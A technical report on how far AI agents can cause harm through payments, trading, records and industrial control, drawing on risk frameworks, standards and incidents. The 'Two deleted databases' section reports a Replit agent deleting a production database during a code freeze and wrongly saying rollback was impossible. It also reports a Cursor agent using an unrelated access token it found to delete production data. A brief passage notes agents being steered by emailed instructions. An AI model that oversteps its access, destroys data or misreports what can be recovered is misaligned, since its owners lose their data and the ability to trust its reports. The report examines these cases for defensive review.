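The rubric's sample scores show how much the result depends on the scorer. The rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority" and 1 for read-only or advisory access, yet the typical payment agent scores 1 and is placed in Tier 2. A question-answering system that only advises people is placed in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. If the payment agent can complete transactions by itself, the rubric's wording puts it in Tier 3 too.

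This table applies the three frameworks to the accounts-payable agent's transfers:

| | Otten and colleagues | Safin and Balta | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, $50,000 limit | High risk | Agency L5, autonomy L5 | Tier 3 |
| No approval, $50 limit | Probably lower | No change | No change |
| $50,000 limit, and a checker releases each payment | Lower | Agency L4, autonomy L4 | Still Tier 3, because the agent uses an outside bank's system |
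| Evidence for the framework | Two illustrative examples | Two worked examples, without measurements | Hypothetical scores for seven types of agent |

Safin and Balta's separation is the most useful for describing a system because it shows whether a safeguard changed the action or the supervision. Liu and colleagues' rule is a cautious way to screen many agents, but it distinguishes poorly between them. It puts four of their seven sample agents in Tier 3, none in Tier 1, and even a tool that only completes lines of code in Tier 2.

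### Whether classes give false precision

A class may only rank agents, even if it looks like a measurement. Suppose one agent scores 2 and 2 on two dimensions, and another scores 1 and 3, where 3 is the worst level. Both average 2. If the worst level is really ten times as bad as the lowest, it should score 10, which raises the second agent's average to 5.5 even though neither agent has changed.

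Liu and colleagues report averages to two decimal places, such as 1.25 for the payment agent, and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Their average never affects the tier, because an agent that scores 1 throughout always averages 1, and a single score of 2 or 3 determines the tier regardless of the average.

The same objection applies to the established standards. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about how dependable a system is once its developers have followed the practices for a given SIL.

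The usual alternative, an estimated failure rate, can mislead even more. Without close to 34 years of evidence, a claim that a payment agent fails once in 100,000 hours is more precise but no better supported. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) presents both quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing an integrity level, and leaves the choice between them to the sector and the circumstances.

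A class is defensible when it is used only to decide how much work and protection a system needs. Adding ratings makes sense when each step on a scale represents a similar ratio, as the steps for exposure and controllability roughly do for cars. The steps on the financial severity scale don't, so the reviewer should test how much the class depends on the severity rating. With no check on the bank details, S1 would give class B, S2 class C and S3 class D. The reviewer should record this as "C, but B to D depending on the severity rating" and give the reason for choosing S2.

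The car makers' failure targets should not carry over with the letter, because they apply to random hardware failures and are unrelated to how often a language model accepts a forged invoice as genuine.

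## Classifying reach through payments and trading

How much damage a payment channel can do depends on the amount per transaction, the rate of transactions, the choice of payee, and whether payments are final. A payment is final once nobody can reverse it without the recipient's help.

Which accounts an agent can pay affects who ends up with the money after a mistake. If the bank lets an agent pay only accounts on a list that a finance manager keeps, a faulty agent could still pay a bill twice, but the supplier could credit the extra payment against the next invoice. If the agent can pay any account, the money may go to a thief. The accounts-payable agent pays only suppliers on file, but it can also edit their bank details, so in effect it can pay anyone.

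### Who can take a payment back

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback | Usually 120 days | Fraud, goods that never arrived or were wrong, processing errors |
| US batch transfer (ACH credit) | The sender's bank, if the money is still in the account | Five banking days after settlement | Wrong payee, wrong amount, wrong date, duplicate |
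| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | None that guarantees a refund | Mainly errors and fraud |
| Instant payment | The recipient or their bank, if they agree | None that guarantees a refund | Mainly errors and fraud |
| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | None | Goodwill |

Whether a deadline helps depends on how soon someone notices the error. If the finance team spots a wrong batch transfer within an hour, the bank can still send a reversal. If the first complaint arrives after a month, as in the bank-details example, the five-day period for a reversal has ended. A card payment could still be charged back then, but companies rarely pay $50,000 invoices by card.

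Some protections pay the victim back without reversing the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to many victims who were tricked into sending an instant payment. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a company with $20 million in the bank would not qualify. Issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze stolen tokens, which stops the thief from spending them but does not by itself return them.

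Banks can also catch a wrong payee before the money leaves. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. Companies that submit payments in bulk can opt out, so the payments an accounts-payable agent is most likely to make can go unchecked. In the US, a bank that receives a wire may generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number identify different people.

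### Knight Capital

Trading software can lose money faster than a payment tool because it can send thousands of orders a second. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

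The router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled.

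In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders that Knight's customers had not asked for.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. As the losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

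| | Total |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that triggered the fault | 212 |
| Trades | Over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Unwanted positions | About $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold short |
| Loss | Over $460 million |

The router made about 1,500 trades a second, each of roughly 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would have blocked almost none of them.

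The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, because Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back the ones it had sold, whereas a payment to a thief can lose the whole amount. A reviewer of a trading agent therefore has to estimate both how large a position the agent could build and how far prices might move. The agent's own orders can move prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

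The SEC found several controls missing:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- It had no firm-wide limit that could block orders. The account in which the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router.
- Its main risk monitor relied on people to watch it. The monitor sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.
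- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second, so only an automatic block could have enforced it.

### Rating the order router

On the US military's software criticality matrix, the loss counts as catastrophic because it was 46 times the $10 million threshold. The router belongs in control category 1 because nothing independent could stop it in time. A reviewer might argue for category 2 because people were watching the monitor, but the index would be 1 either way.

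An automatic limit would have made more difference. If one had capped the positions at $2 million, a 7% loss would have been $140,000, which is marginal and gives index 3 even in category 1. The limit would then need the scrutiny of index 1, because it alone would prevent a router fault from causing a catastrophic loss.

The router would probably have looked negligible if each 100-share trade had been rated separately, just as the accounts-payable agent does when each transfer is rated separately.

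### A legal limit on reach

Knight was already under a legal duty to have such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves, and has four main requirements:

1. Controls must block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
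2. Controls must block orders that are outside set price or size ranges, or that appear to be duplicates. The ranges can apply to single orders or to all orders over a short period.
3. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, with narrow exceptions.
4. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule doesn't set amounts, so each broker has to choose suitable limits. The rule applies however trading decisions are made, so an AI agent that trades through a broker faces the same kind of limit as a person or an ordinary program.

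The third requirement is a good model for payment agents because it prevents whoever is trading from controlling the limit. A $50,000 cap in a payment tool fails this requirement if the agent or the team that runs it can edit the cap, while a limit at the bank would pass if only the finance director could change it.

The rule did not ensure that the controls existed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule. When Knight assessed its compliance in 2011, staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A few months later, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight then fixed only the system involved. A reviewer should therefore start from what the software could do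 and look for missing controls, instead of only testing those on the owner's list.

### How agents pay

Agents can now reach payment systems through published tools. Stein counted 46 MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, many of them built for cryptocurrency. The full study gives 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. These counts of published servers don't measure how much money agents move.

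Stein also graded servers from 0 to 4 on what they can do with payments:

| Grade | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link for someone else to complete |
| 3 | Execute a payment through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Execute a payment directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet |

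A language model assigned the grades, and six human reviewers agreed with it 83% of the time. The scale mostly measures how directly a tool moves money, though Stein calls it a scale of payment autonomy. Moving from grade 3 to grade 4 also tends to remove the company that could block or refund a payment. The accounts-payable agent has grade 3 because it pays through a bank.

Payment and AI companies have built schemes to show that an agent has permission to pay. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its first version, the user signs a "mandate", a digital record that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. If the user is present at the purchase, the mandate covers a particular basket of goods at a particular price. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, it sets conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date.

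Other schemes limit the payment credential. In 2025, OpenAI and Stripe introduced a token that works only for a specific seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Mastercard and Visa also announced schemes that year in which an agent pays with a token instead of the card number.

As of September 2026, there was still no common way to describe a payment agent's authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft from a group that includes a former head of the US national bank regulator, finds no published standard for stating what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. It also reports that agent platforms increasingly issue their own identity credentials, each in its own format. US banking regulators left AI agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, but in July Singapore's financial regulator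 published a reference design that checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action.

### What a signed mandate binds

A mandate can fix the payee, the maximum amount and the expiry date. If the payment system checks every payment against the mandate, even a tricked agent cannot exceed those terms, so the mandate is an imposed limit on reach.

A purchase made under a valid mandate can still be a bad one. If an employee signs a mandate for $50,000 because of a forged invoice, the signature is valid but the company still loses the money. Whether the payment can be reversed depends on the payment method, not the mandate. The mandate may even make a refund harder to get, because the seller can use it as evidence that the customer approved the payment.

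The agent's reach also depends on whether the mandate specifies the payee's account or only its name. Suppose the company signs a mandate to pay "Acme Ltd" up to $50,000, and the payment system looks up Acme's account in the supplier records. If the agent has changed the account number there, the payment satisfies the mandate but goes to the wrong account. The same payment would fail if the mandate included the account number from Acme's signed contract.

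A mandate covers only the payments that need one, so an agent that also holds the company's bank login can pay without a mandate. Separate mandates also need a limit on their total, just as separate transfers do.

### Twelve classes of financial action

Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of action for agents in financial services.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
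| A2 Analyse | Reconcile accounts in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to handle a case | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Update a customer record | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partial |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Trade within a cancellation window | Partial |
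| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | None |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | None, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | None, and adds risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Extends what the agent can do |

Every deployment gets lists of permitted and prohibited classes. An auditor can compare these lists with the agent's actual permissions. If A9 is listed as prohibited, for example, a login that can release wires would contradict the list. Hsu and colleagues describe the classes separately from the agent's autonomy and controls. On the action scale alone, they consider an assistant that drafts a wire for one-click approval riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads.

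The classes are not strictly ordered by reversibility, since A8 is easier to reverse than A7. They also don't distinguish payment methods or amounts, so a $50 card payment and a $50,000 wire are both A9, although the card payment may be open to a chargeback for months. Hsu and colleagues record caps on value and volume separately, among the agent's controls.

An agent that handles payment exceptions at a bank illustrates the scheme. It is allowed to read, analyse, draft and write internally, but not to move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. If it tries to move funds, a control blocks the call and logs the attempt. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the agent's approval until the agent has been retested.

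This example has a gap if the agent's internal writes can include payees' account numbers. The agent could then redirect a payment that someone else releases, without taking an A9 action. Hsu and colleagues recognise a similar problem when one agent prepares a transaction and another submits it, and they classify the combined action. The same treatment should apply when a clerk takes the second step.

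The scheme is still a proposal. One of the first planned tests will check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

### Seven classes and a budget

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a program between an agent and its tools that estimates a cautious reserve for each risky action, much as an insurer sets money aside for a possible claim. If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If not, the program substitutes a safer action based on the original action's class.

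The program checks the classes in the order of this table and uses the first that fits.

| Class | Example | Substitute if the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Email a customer | Refer to a person |
| Large sum | Refund above a set threshold | Draft for approval |
| Small sum | Coupon within the threshold | None needed |
| Destructive change | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
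| Reversible change | Update a row | Show the change without making it |
| Addition | Add a row | None needed |
| Read-only | View an order | None needed |

External commitments rank above large sums because Chen considers them the hardest to insure. The loss from a payment can be measured in money, but the program cannot undo an obligation to an outsider, and Chen argues that no budget can put a price on reversing one. This argument is reasonable for a promise with no stated limit, but less convincing for a routine email, which also ranks above a $50 million transfer between the company's own accounts.

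Chen's own test shows that the ranking does not order actions by cost. In a simulation with five customer-service scenarios, a growing budget allowed external commitments before large sums, because large sums needed bigger reserves. A reviewer should therefore use the classes to decide what happens to a refused action and assess the possible loss separately.

In this simulation, the budget did better than a simple cap. The cap allowed 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by the importance of each action, with an average loss of $287. A budget of 700 units allowed 77%, with a loss of $147. Without any limit, the loss was $302. These results depend on five invented scenarios and the losses Chen assigned to them.

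Small sums need no reserve, which creates a loophole. In another of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and did not fit a budget of 500. Split into ten $50 coupons, the same $500 needed no reserve at all and went through. Chen closed the loophole by adding up the payments between a merchant and a customer over a period and calculating one reserve for the total:

reserve = 1.5 × (total − 50), or zero if the total is 50 or less

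The ten coupons then need 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the single refund, and the program rejects the whole set before paying any of them.

### Both schemes on the accounts-payable agent

The last two rows are for changes the owner might make to the agent.

| Action | Hsu and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | A1 | Read-only |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | A5 | Reversible change |
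| Release a $50 transfer | A9 | Small sum or external commitment |
| Release a $50,000 transfer | A9 | Depends on the threshold, or external commitment |
| Release a transfer that the company can cancel for four hours | Arguably A8 | No clear change |
| Email a supplier a promise to pay | A7 | External commitment |

The two schemes rank promises differently. Hsu and colleagues place an email to an outsider below a payment, while Chen places it above. For this agent, the lower rank suits an email that confirms a payment date, and the higher rank suits one that accepts a new contract.

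It is unclear which of Chen's classes the transfers belong to. A payment through a bank seems to be an external commitment, which Chen defines to include changes made through outside systems. But Chen's examples put refunds in the monetary classes, and refunds also go to outsiders. If transfers count as monetary and the owner sets the threshold at $50,000, every transfer is a small sum that needs no reserve, so the agent could send its full $10 million a day. A limit on the company's total payments, like the firm-wide limit in Rule 15c3-5, would prevent this, but adding up payments by supplier would not if the 200 transfers went to 200 suppliers.

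Both schemes treat the edit to bank details as reversible, although it can send the clerk's next payment of $400,000 to the wrong account. A reviewer can correct this by giving the edit the same class as the payment it affects, which is A9 or a large sum, depending on the scheme. The lower class is justified if the bank checks the account number against the signed contract before every payment.

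## Classifying reach through records

An agent that edits a record changes only a few characters of stored text, and most of the harm comes later, when someone acts on the record. A wrong account number sends a payment to the wrong account, as in the bank-details example, and a wrong dose can poison a patient. The reach of write access therefore depends on who reads the record, what they do next, and whether they first check it against another source.

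### What a wrong entry can cause

| Kind of record | Who relies on it | What a wrong entry can cause | What a correction may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private file | Its owner | The owner makes a mistake or loses work | The owner's mistake |
| Shared database | Colleagues, customers and other programs | Staff ship goods to the wrong address | The shipped goods, and copies in other systems |
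| Authoritative register (land, identity, credit) | Strangers, such as house buyers, officials and lenders | A buyer pays someone who doesn't own the house, an office stops a living person's pension, or a bank refuses a loan | A completed sale, unpaid rent, or a missed purchase |
| Health record | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists | A patient gets the wrong treatment | The injury |
| Access-rights record | Every computer that checks it | An outsider gets in, or staff can't | Stolen data, and any accounts the outsider created |

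A file's location doesn't determine which row it belongs in. For example, a spreadsheet on one person's laptop is a private file until a payroll program starts importing it.

Authoritative registers are a special case because people use them instead of checking for themselves. In Germany, someone who buys land in good faith from a wrongly registered owner generally becomes its owner, so the true owner can lose the land because of a mistaken entry.

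### The US government's three ratings

The US government rates the information in its own systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which engineers usually cite as FIPS 199. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard leaves out classified information and national security systems, and NIST lists no later version. A reviewer rates the harm that would follow from losing each of three things:

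- Confidentiality: someone sees information they have no right to see.
- Integrity: someone changes or destroys information without authorisation.
- Availability: people can't get the information when they need it.

| Level | Effect on the organisation's main tasks | Damage and financial loss | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It performs them noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | It performs them significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but not life-threatening |
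| High | It can't perform at least one of them | Major | Death or life-threatening injury |

Most systems hold several types of information. The system gets the highest level that any of them has, separately for each of the three. NIST gives the example of a computer system that controls the power supply of a large military base:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
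| Sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | High | High |

In the example, managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could also reveal how the system works.

A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), sets a system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings, so this system is high-impact. That level determines the minimum set of security controls the system needs.

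*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) suggests starting levels for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of common types of government information. It rates integrity as moderate for payment information and high for clinical information, and rates confidentiality and availability as low for both. These levels may change, since NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) is a working draft of a revision.

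### What the ratings capture and what they miss

Deleting a company's customer database injures nobody, so it would rate S0 on the car makers' severity scale, but it could rate high under FIPS 199 if the company couldn't do business without the database. FIPS 199 also covers leaks and deliberate tampering.

It also distinguishes a missing record from a wrong one. A nurse who can't open a medication list knows to ask a doctor, but a wrong list looks the same as a correct one. That is a good reason to rate clinical information low for availability and high for integrity.

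How much harm an entry can do depends on who relies on it. Stine and colleagues give payment information a starting rating of moderate, but they warn that a misdirected payment can be life-threatening if it is a benefit that someone lives on.

FIPS 199's main gap is that it rates the information a system holds, but not the authority of the programs that write it. NIST acknowledges that programs could be rated too, but leaves them out for simplicity, assuming that the information's rating already covers the worst case. An agent that can read one patient's chart and an agent that can rewrite every chart therefore both work in a "high-impact system". Limits on what a program may do appear only in NIST's companion standard, as a control that organisations must apply, so removing an agent's write access doesn't change the system's category.

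A reviewer can fill this gap by counting only the ratings that the agent's permissions affect. For clinical information:

| What the agent can do | Ratings that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read charts, with no way to pass anything on | None | No reach through the chart |
| Read charts and email outsiders | Confidentiality | Low, or moderate for records that privacy law protects |
| Change entries | Integrity | High |
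| Delete entries | Integrity and availability | High |

NIST requires password files and encryption keys to be protected as strongly as the most sensitive information on the system. By the same logic, permission to edit access-rights records should get the highest level assigned to anything those rights could give access to.

FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity as an *unauthorised* change, and an agent that enters the wrong dose through its own login is arguably authorised. A reviewer should count such errors anyway, because the patient gets the same dose whether or not the change was authorised. Stine and colleagues base the integrity level on what the information is for, regardless of how long a wrong entry would take to detect. An error fixed within a minute rates the same as one that lasts a month, so the reviewer has to record the time to detection separately.

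### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. The user, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was nine days into a trial of the agent. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze. But the agent could still write to the live database while developing software, so instructions were the only safeguard against unwanted changes to it.

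The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which blocks the agent's path to production data instead of asking the agent not to use it.

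The route was less obvious in the second case. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account is summarised in VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working in staging, a separate testing environment, when its credentials didn't match. It found an access token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held production data.

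TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the damage on the token's broad permissions, a Railway interface that required no confirmation, and backups stored on the same volume as the live data, which meant one call erased both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data.

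Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover anything, and PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

Much of the public evidence in both cases comes from the customers and companies involved, so the agents' reasons are uncertain. Their access is easier to establish, and a reviewer could have checked it beforehand. At PocketOS, a list of the credentials the owner had deliberately given the agent would not have included the token. The search for credentials has to include every file the agent can read, because a key inside one can open a new channel.

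Both cases also show why a reviewer should test recovery in advance. The Replit agent and Railway each gave a wrong first answer about whether the data was recoverable. A reviewer should not count a backup if the token that can delete the data can also delete the backup.

### A medication list that is wrong for six hours

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital copies prescriptions from doctors' letters into patients' charts. At 9:00 it enters a blood thinner as 10 mg a day instead of 1 mg. At 15:00 a pharmacist notices the error and restores the old entry from the chart's history.

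| Time | Who read the list | What they did | What remains after 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | A nurse | Gave the patient 10 mg | The drug in the patient's blood |
| 10:30 | Pharmacy software | Ordered two weeks of tablets for the patient to take home | The wrong tablets |
| 11:30 | A surgeon | Postponed an operation because of the high dose | The lost place in the operating schedule |
| 12:30 | A letter-writing program | Copied the list into a letter to the family doctor | A letter that still says 10 mg |
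| 13:30 | A physiotherapist | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14:30 | A second nurse | Nothing, because the next dose was not due | Nothing |

Six readers saw the wrong entry and four acted on it. At 15:00 the list is identical to the one at 8:59, but all four effects remain. The edit met the conditions for exact restoration (class R1) only until the nurse relied on it at 9:30.

The number of people and programs who see an error depends on how often they read the record and how long the error lasts:

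expected reads = reads per hour × hours until correction

Here that is 1 × 6 = 6 reads. If the agent made the same mistake on 50 similar lists, the expected total would be 300 reads, and about 200 of those readers would act.

If reads come at random at this rate, the chance that nobody has seen the entry after t hours is e^(−t):

| Time until correction | Chance that nobody has read the entry |
|---|---|
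| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 61% |
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 6 hours | 0.2% |

Real reads are less random than this. Nurses usually open a medication list just before giving a dose, so the most important deadline is the next dose. A pharmacist who reviews all changes once an hour would still miss an entry the agent made ten minutes before the medication round.

Once someone has acted on a wrong entry, the hospital has to find the people who read it as well as fix it. The hospital can identify the nurse from the chart's access log, and the nurse can alert a doctor to test the patient's blood and perhaps give an antidote. The pharmacy can retrieve the tablets. The letter's readers are harder to find, because the hospital's log doesn't show who reads it at the family doctor's office.

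Under US credit law, after a credit bureau deletes a disputed entry it found to be wrong, the consumer can have the bureau notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. A reviewer of any agent that writes to shared records should find out whether the record system logs reads, including reads by programs, and whose job it is to tell readers about corrections.

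### Lost data in EU product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats the destruction or corruption of some data as damage in its own right, alongside injury and property damage. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. Products include software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. Compensation can include the cost of recovering the data.

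The right to compensation for data has narrow limits:

- It belongs to natural persons, so a company can't claim for its own losses.
- It excludes data that the person uses for work, even if they also use it privately. The rule for other property is looser, and excludes only things used exclusively for work.
- If the victim can get the data back at no cost, for example from a backup, there is not automatically a loss to compensate.
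- A leak doesn't count as destruction or corruption, though data-protection law may provide a separate claim.
- The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

This is how the directive would treat several losses if a defective product covered by it had caused them:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
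|---|---|---|
| An assistant deletes the only copies of a family's photos | Yes | Private data |
| The same photos come back from a free backup | Probably not | No material loss |
| An assistant deletes a freelancer's folder of family and work files | Not for data the freelancer also uses for work | Professional use |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer database | No | The victim is a company, and the data is professional |
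| A patient is injured by a wrong dose on a medication list | Yes | Personal injury |
| The accounts-payable agent pays a thief | No | Purely financial loss to a company |

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court will presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, unless the manufacturer rebuts this. The European Union also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

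Victims the directive doesn't cover may still have a claim under a contract or other national law. The directive's limits are unsuitable as a severity scale, since it covers the loss of one person's photos but not the loss of a database that a whole company depends on.

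## Classifying reach through infrastructure

A wrong dose on a medication list does no harm until a nurse acts on it. But in a chemical plant or a waterworks, some stored numbers take effect without anyone reading them. If someone changes a tank's target temperature from 80°C to 120°C, a controller starts opening the steam valve within seconds. Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment "operational technology", as opposed to the "information technology" in offices.

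### From a command to a moving valve

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, uses the model to show where AI is typically used. The table adds a heated tank as an example.

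| Level | What happens to the tank | Typical AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5. Business networks | A planner orders a batch for tomorrow | Language models and agents that analyse data and improve workflows |
| 3. Site-wide supervision | Software schedules the batch | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance |
| 2. Local supervision | An operator sets the target to 80°C | Models that spot early signs of a fault |
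| 1. Controllers | A small computer compares the thermometer with the target and adjusts the valve | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 0. Field devices | The valve lets in steam | None, but the sensors supply training data |

Plants with serious hazards also have a separate safety system. In this example, the safety system has its own thermometer, controller and valve, and it cuts off the steam at 95°C regardless of commands from the other levels.

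An agent's reach depends on the level at which it can write:

| Where the agent can write | What it can change | What can still prevent an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Business network | Tomorrow's order | The site's staff, the controller's limits and the safety system |
| Local supervision | The target temperature | The controller's limits and the safety system |
| Controller | The controller's program and limits | The safety system |
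| Safety system | The 95°C cut-off | A mechanical relief valve, if there is one |

Fewer safeguards remain at the lower levels, but an agent there usually controls less equipment. A controller might run one tank, a supervisory system 20 tanks, and a company-wide scheduling system 10 sites. A reviewer should therefore record both how many independent safeguards remain and how much equipment the agent can affect. The battery agent is outside any plant but controls equipment in 150,000 homes.

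The level where an agent runs can also differ from the level where it can write. An agent on an office computer with a remote login to an operator's workstation can do whatever the operator can. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving them standing access to the control network. If the data leaves through a device that physically transmits in only one direction, the agent has no direct channel back, but it still has indirect reach through the people who act on its analysis.

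### How dependable the safety system must be

The process industry uses IEC 61511, its own version of IEC 61508, to grade safety systems. A system like the steam cut-off rarely has to act, so its safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the chance that it fails when needed rather than on failures per hour.

Suppose the ordinary controls let the tank overheat once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst tank once in 5,000 years. The cut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times the tank overheats, which requires SIL 2.

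Suppose the company adds an AI optimiser that runs the tank hotter to save time, so the cut-off has to act once a year. The cut-off must then fail no more than once in every 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. Because the optimiser makes a more dependable cut-off necessary, even though it doesn't act on the cut-off itself, ISO/IEC TR 5469 would put it at usage level C rather than D.

### Zones and security levels

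This calculation assumes that failures happen by chance. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, addresses deliberate attacks. Engineers divide a plant into zones (groups of equipment that need the same protection) and list the conduits (connections) between them. They then assign each zone and conduit a target security level (SL).

| Level | SIL: how often the safety function may fail when needed | SL: what the zone must withstand |
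|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 to 100 times | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Once in 100 to 1,000 times | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 times | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Once in 10,000 to 100,000 times | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

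Although both scales run from 1 to 4, their numbers are not interchangeable. A SIL sets a numerical target for one safety function, while an SL applies to a zone or conduit and describes an attacker, so it does not correspond to a failure rate. Engineers can also set separate SLs for seven topics, such as logins, permissions and data flow, so a zone might need level 3 for logins but only level 1 for confidentiality.

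A high safety integrity level (SIL) does not guarantee good security. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram its controllers, which were certified for functions up to SIL 3. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. IEC 62443 requires engineers to either put safety equipment in a separate zone or treat everything in the shared zone as safety-related.

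An agent that reads outside text and can write to a controller is a route between security zones. An attacker may be able to steer it by emailing it instructions, without knowing anything about industrial systems. A reviewer should include the agent in the plant's zone diagram and check that its least secure input meets the security level of the most sensitive zone it can write to.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

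CISA's guidance takes a firm position on language models, which it warns "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Its other recommendations include:

- Keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide beforehand what level of performance should trigger the switch.
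- Log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, distinct from those of people and other machines.
- Ask equipment suppliers what AI their products contain, whether it needs an internet connection, and whether the operator can turn it off.

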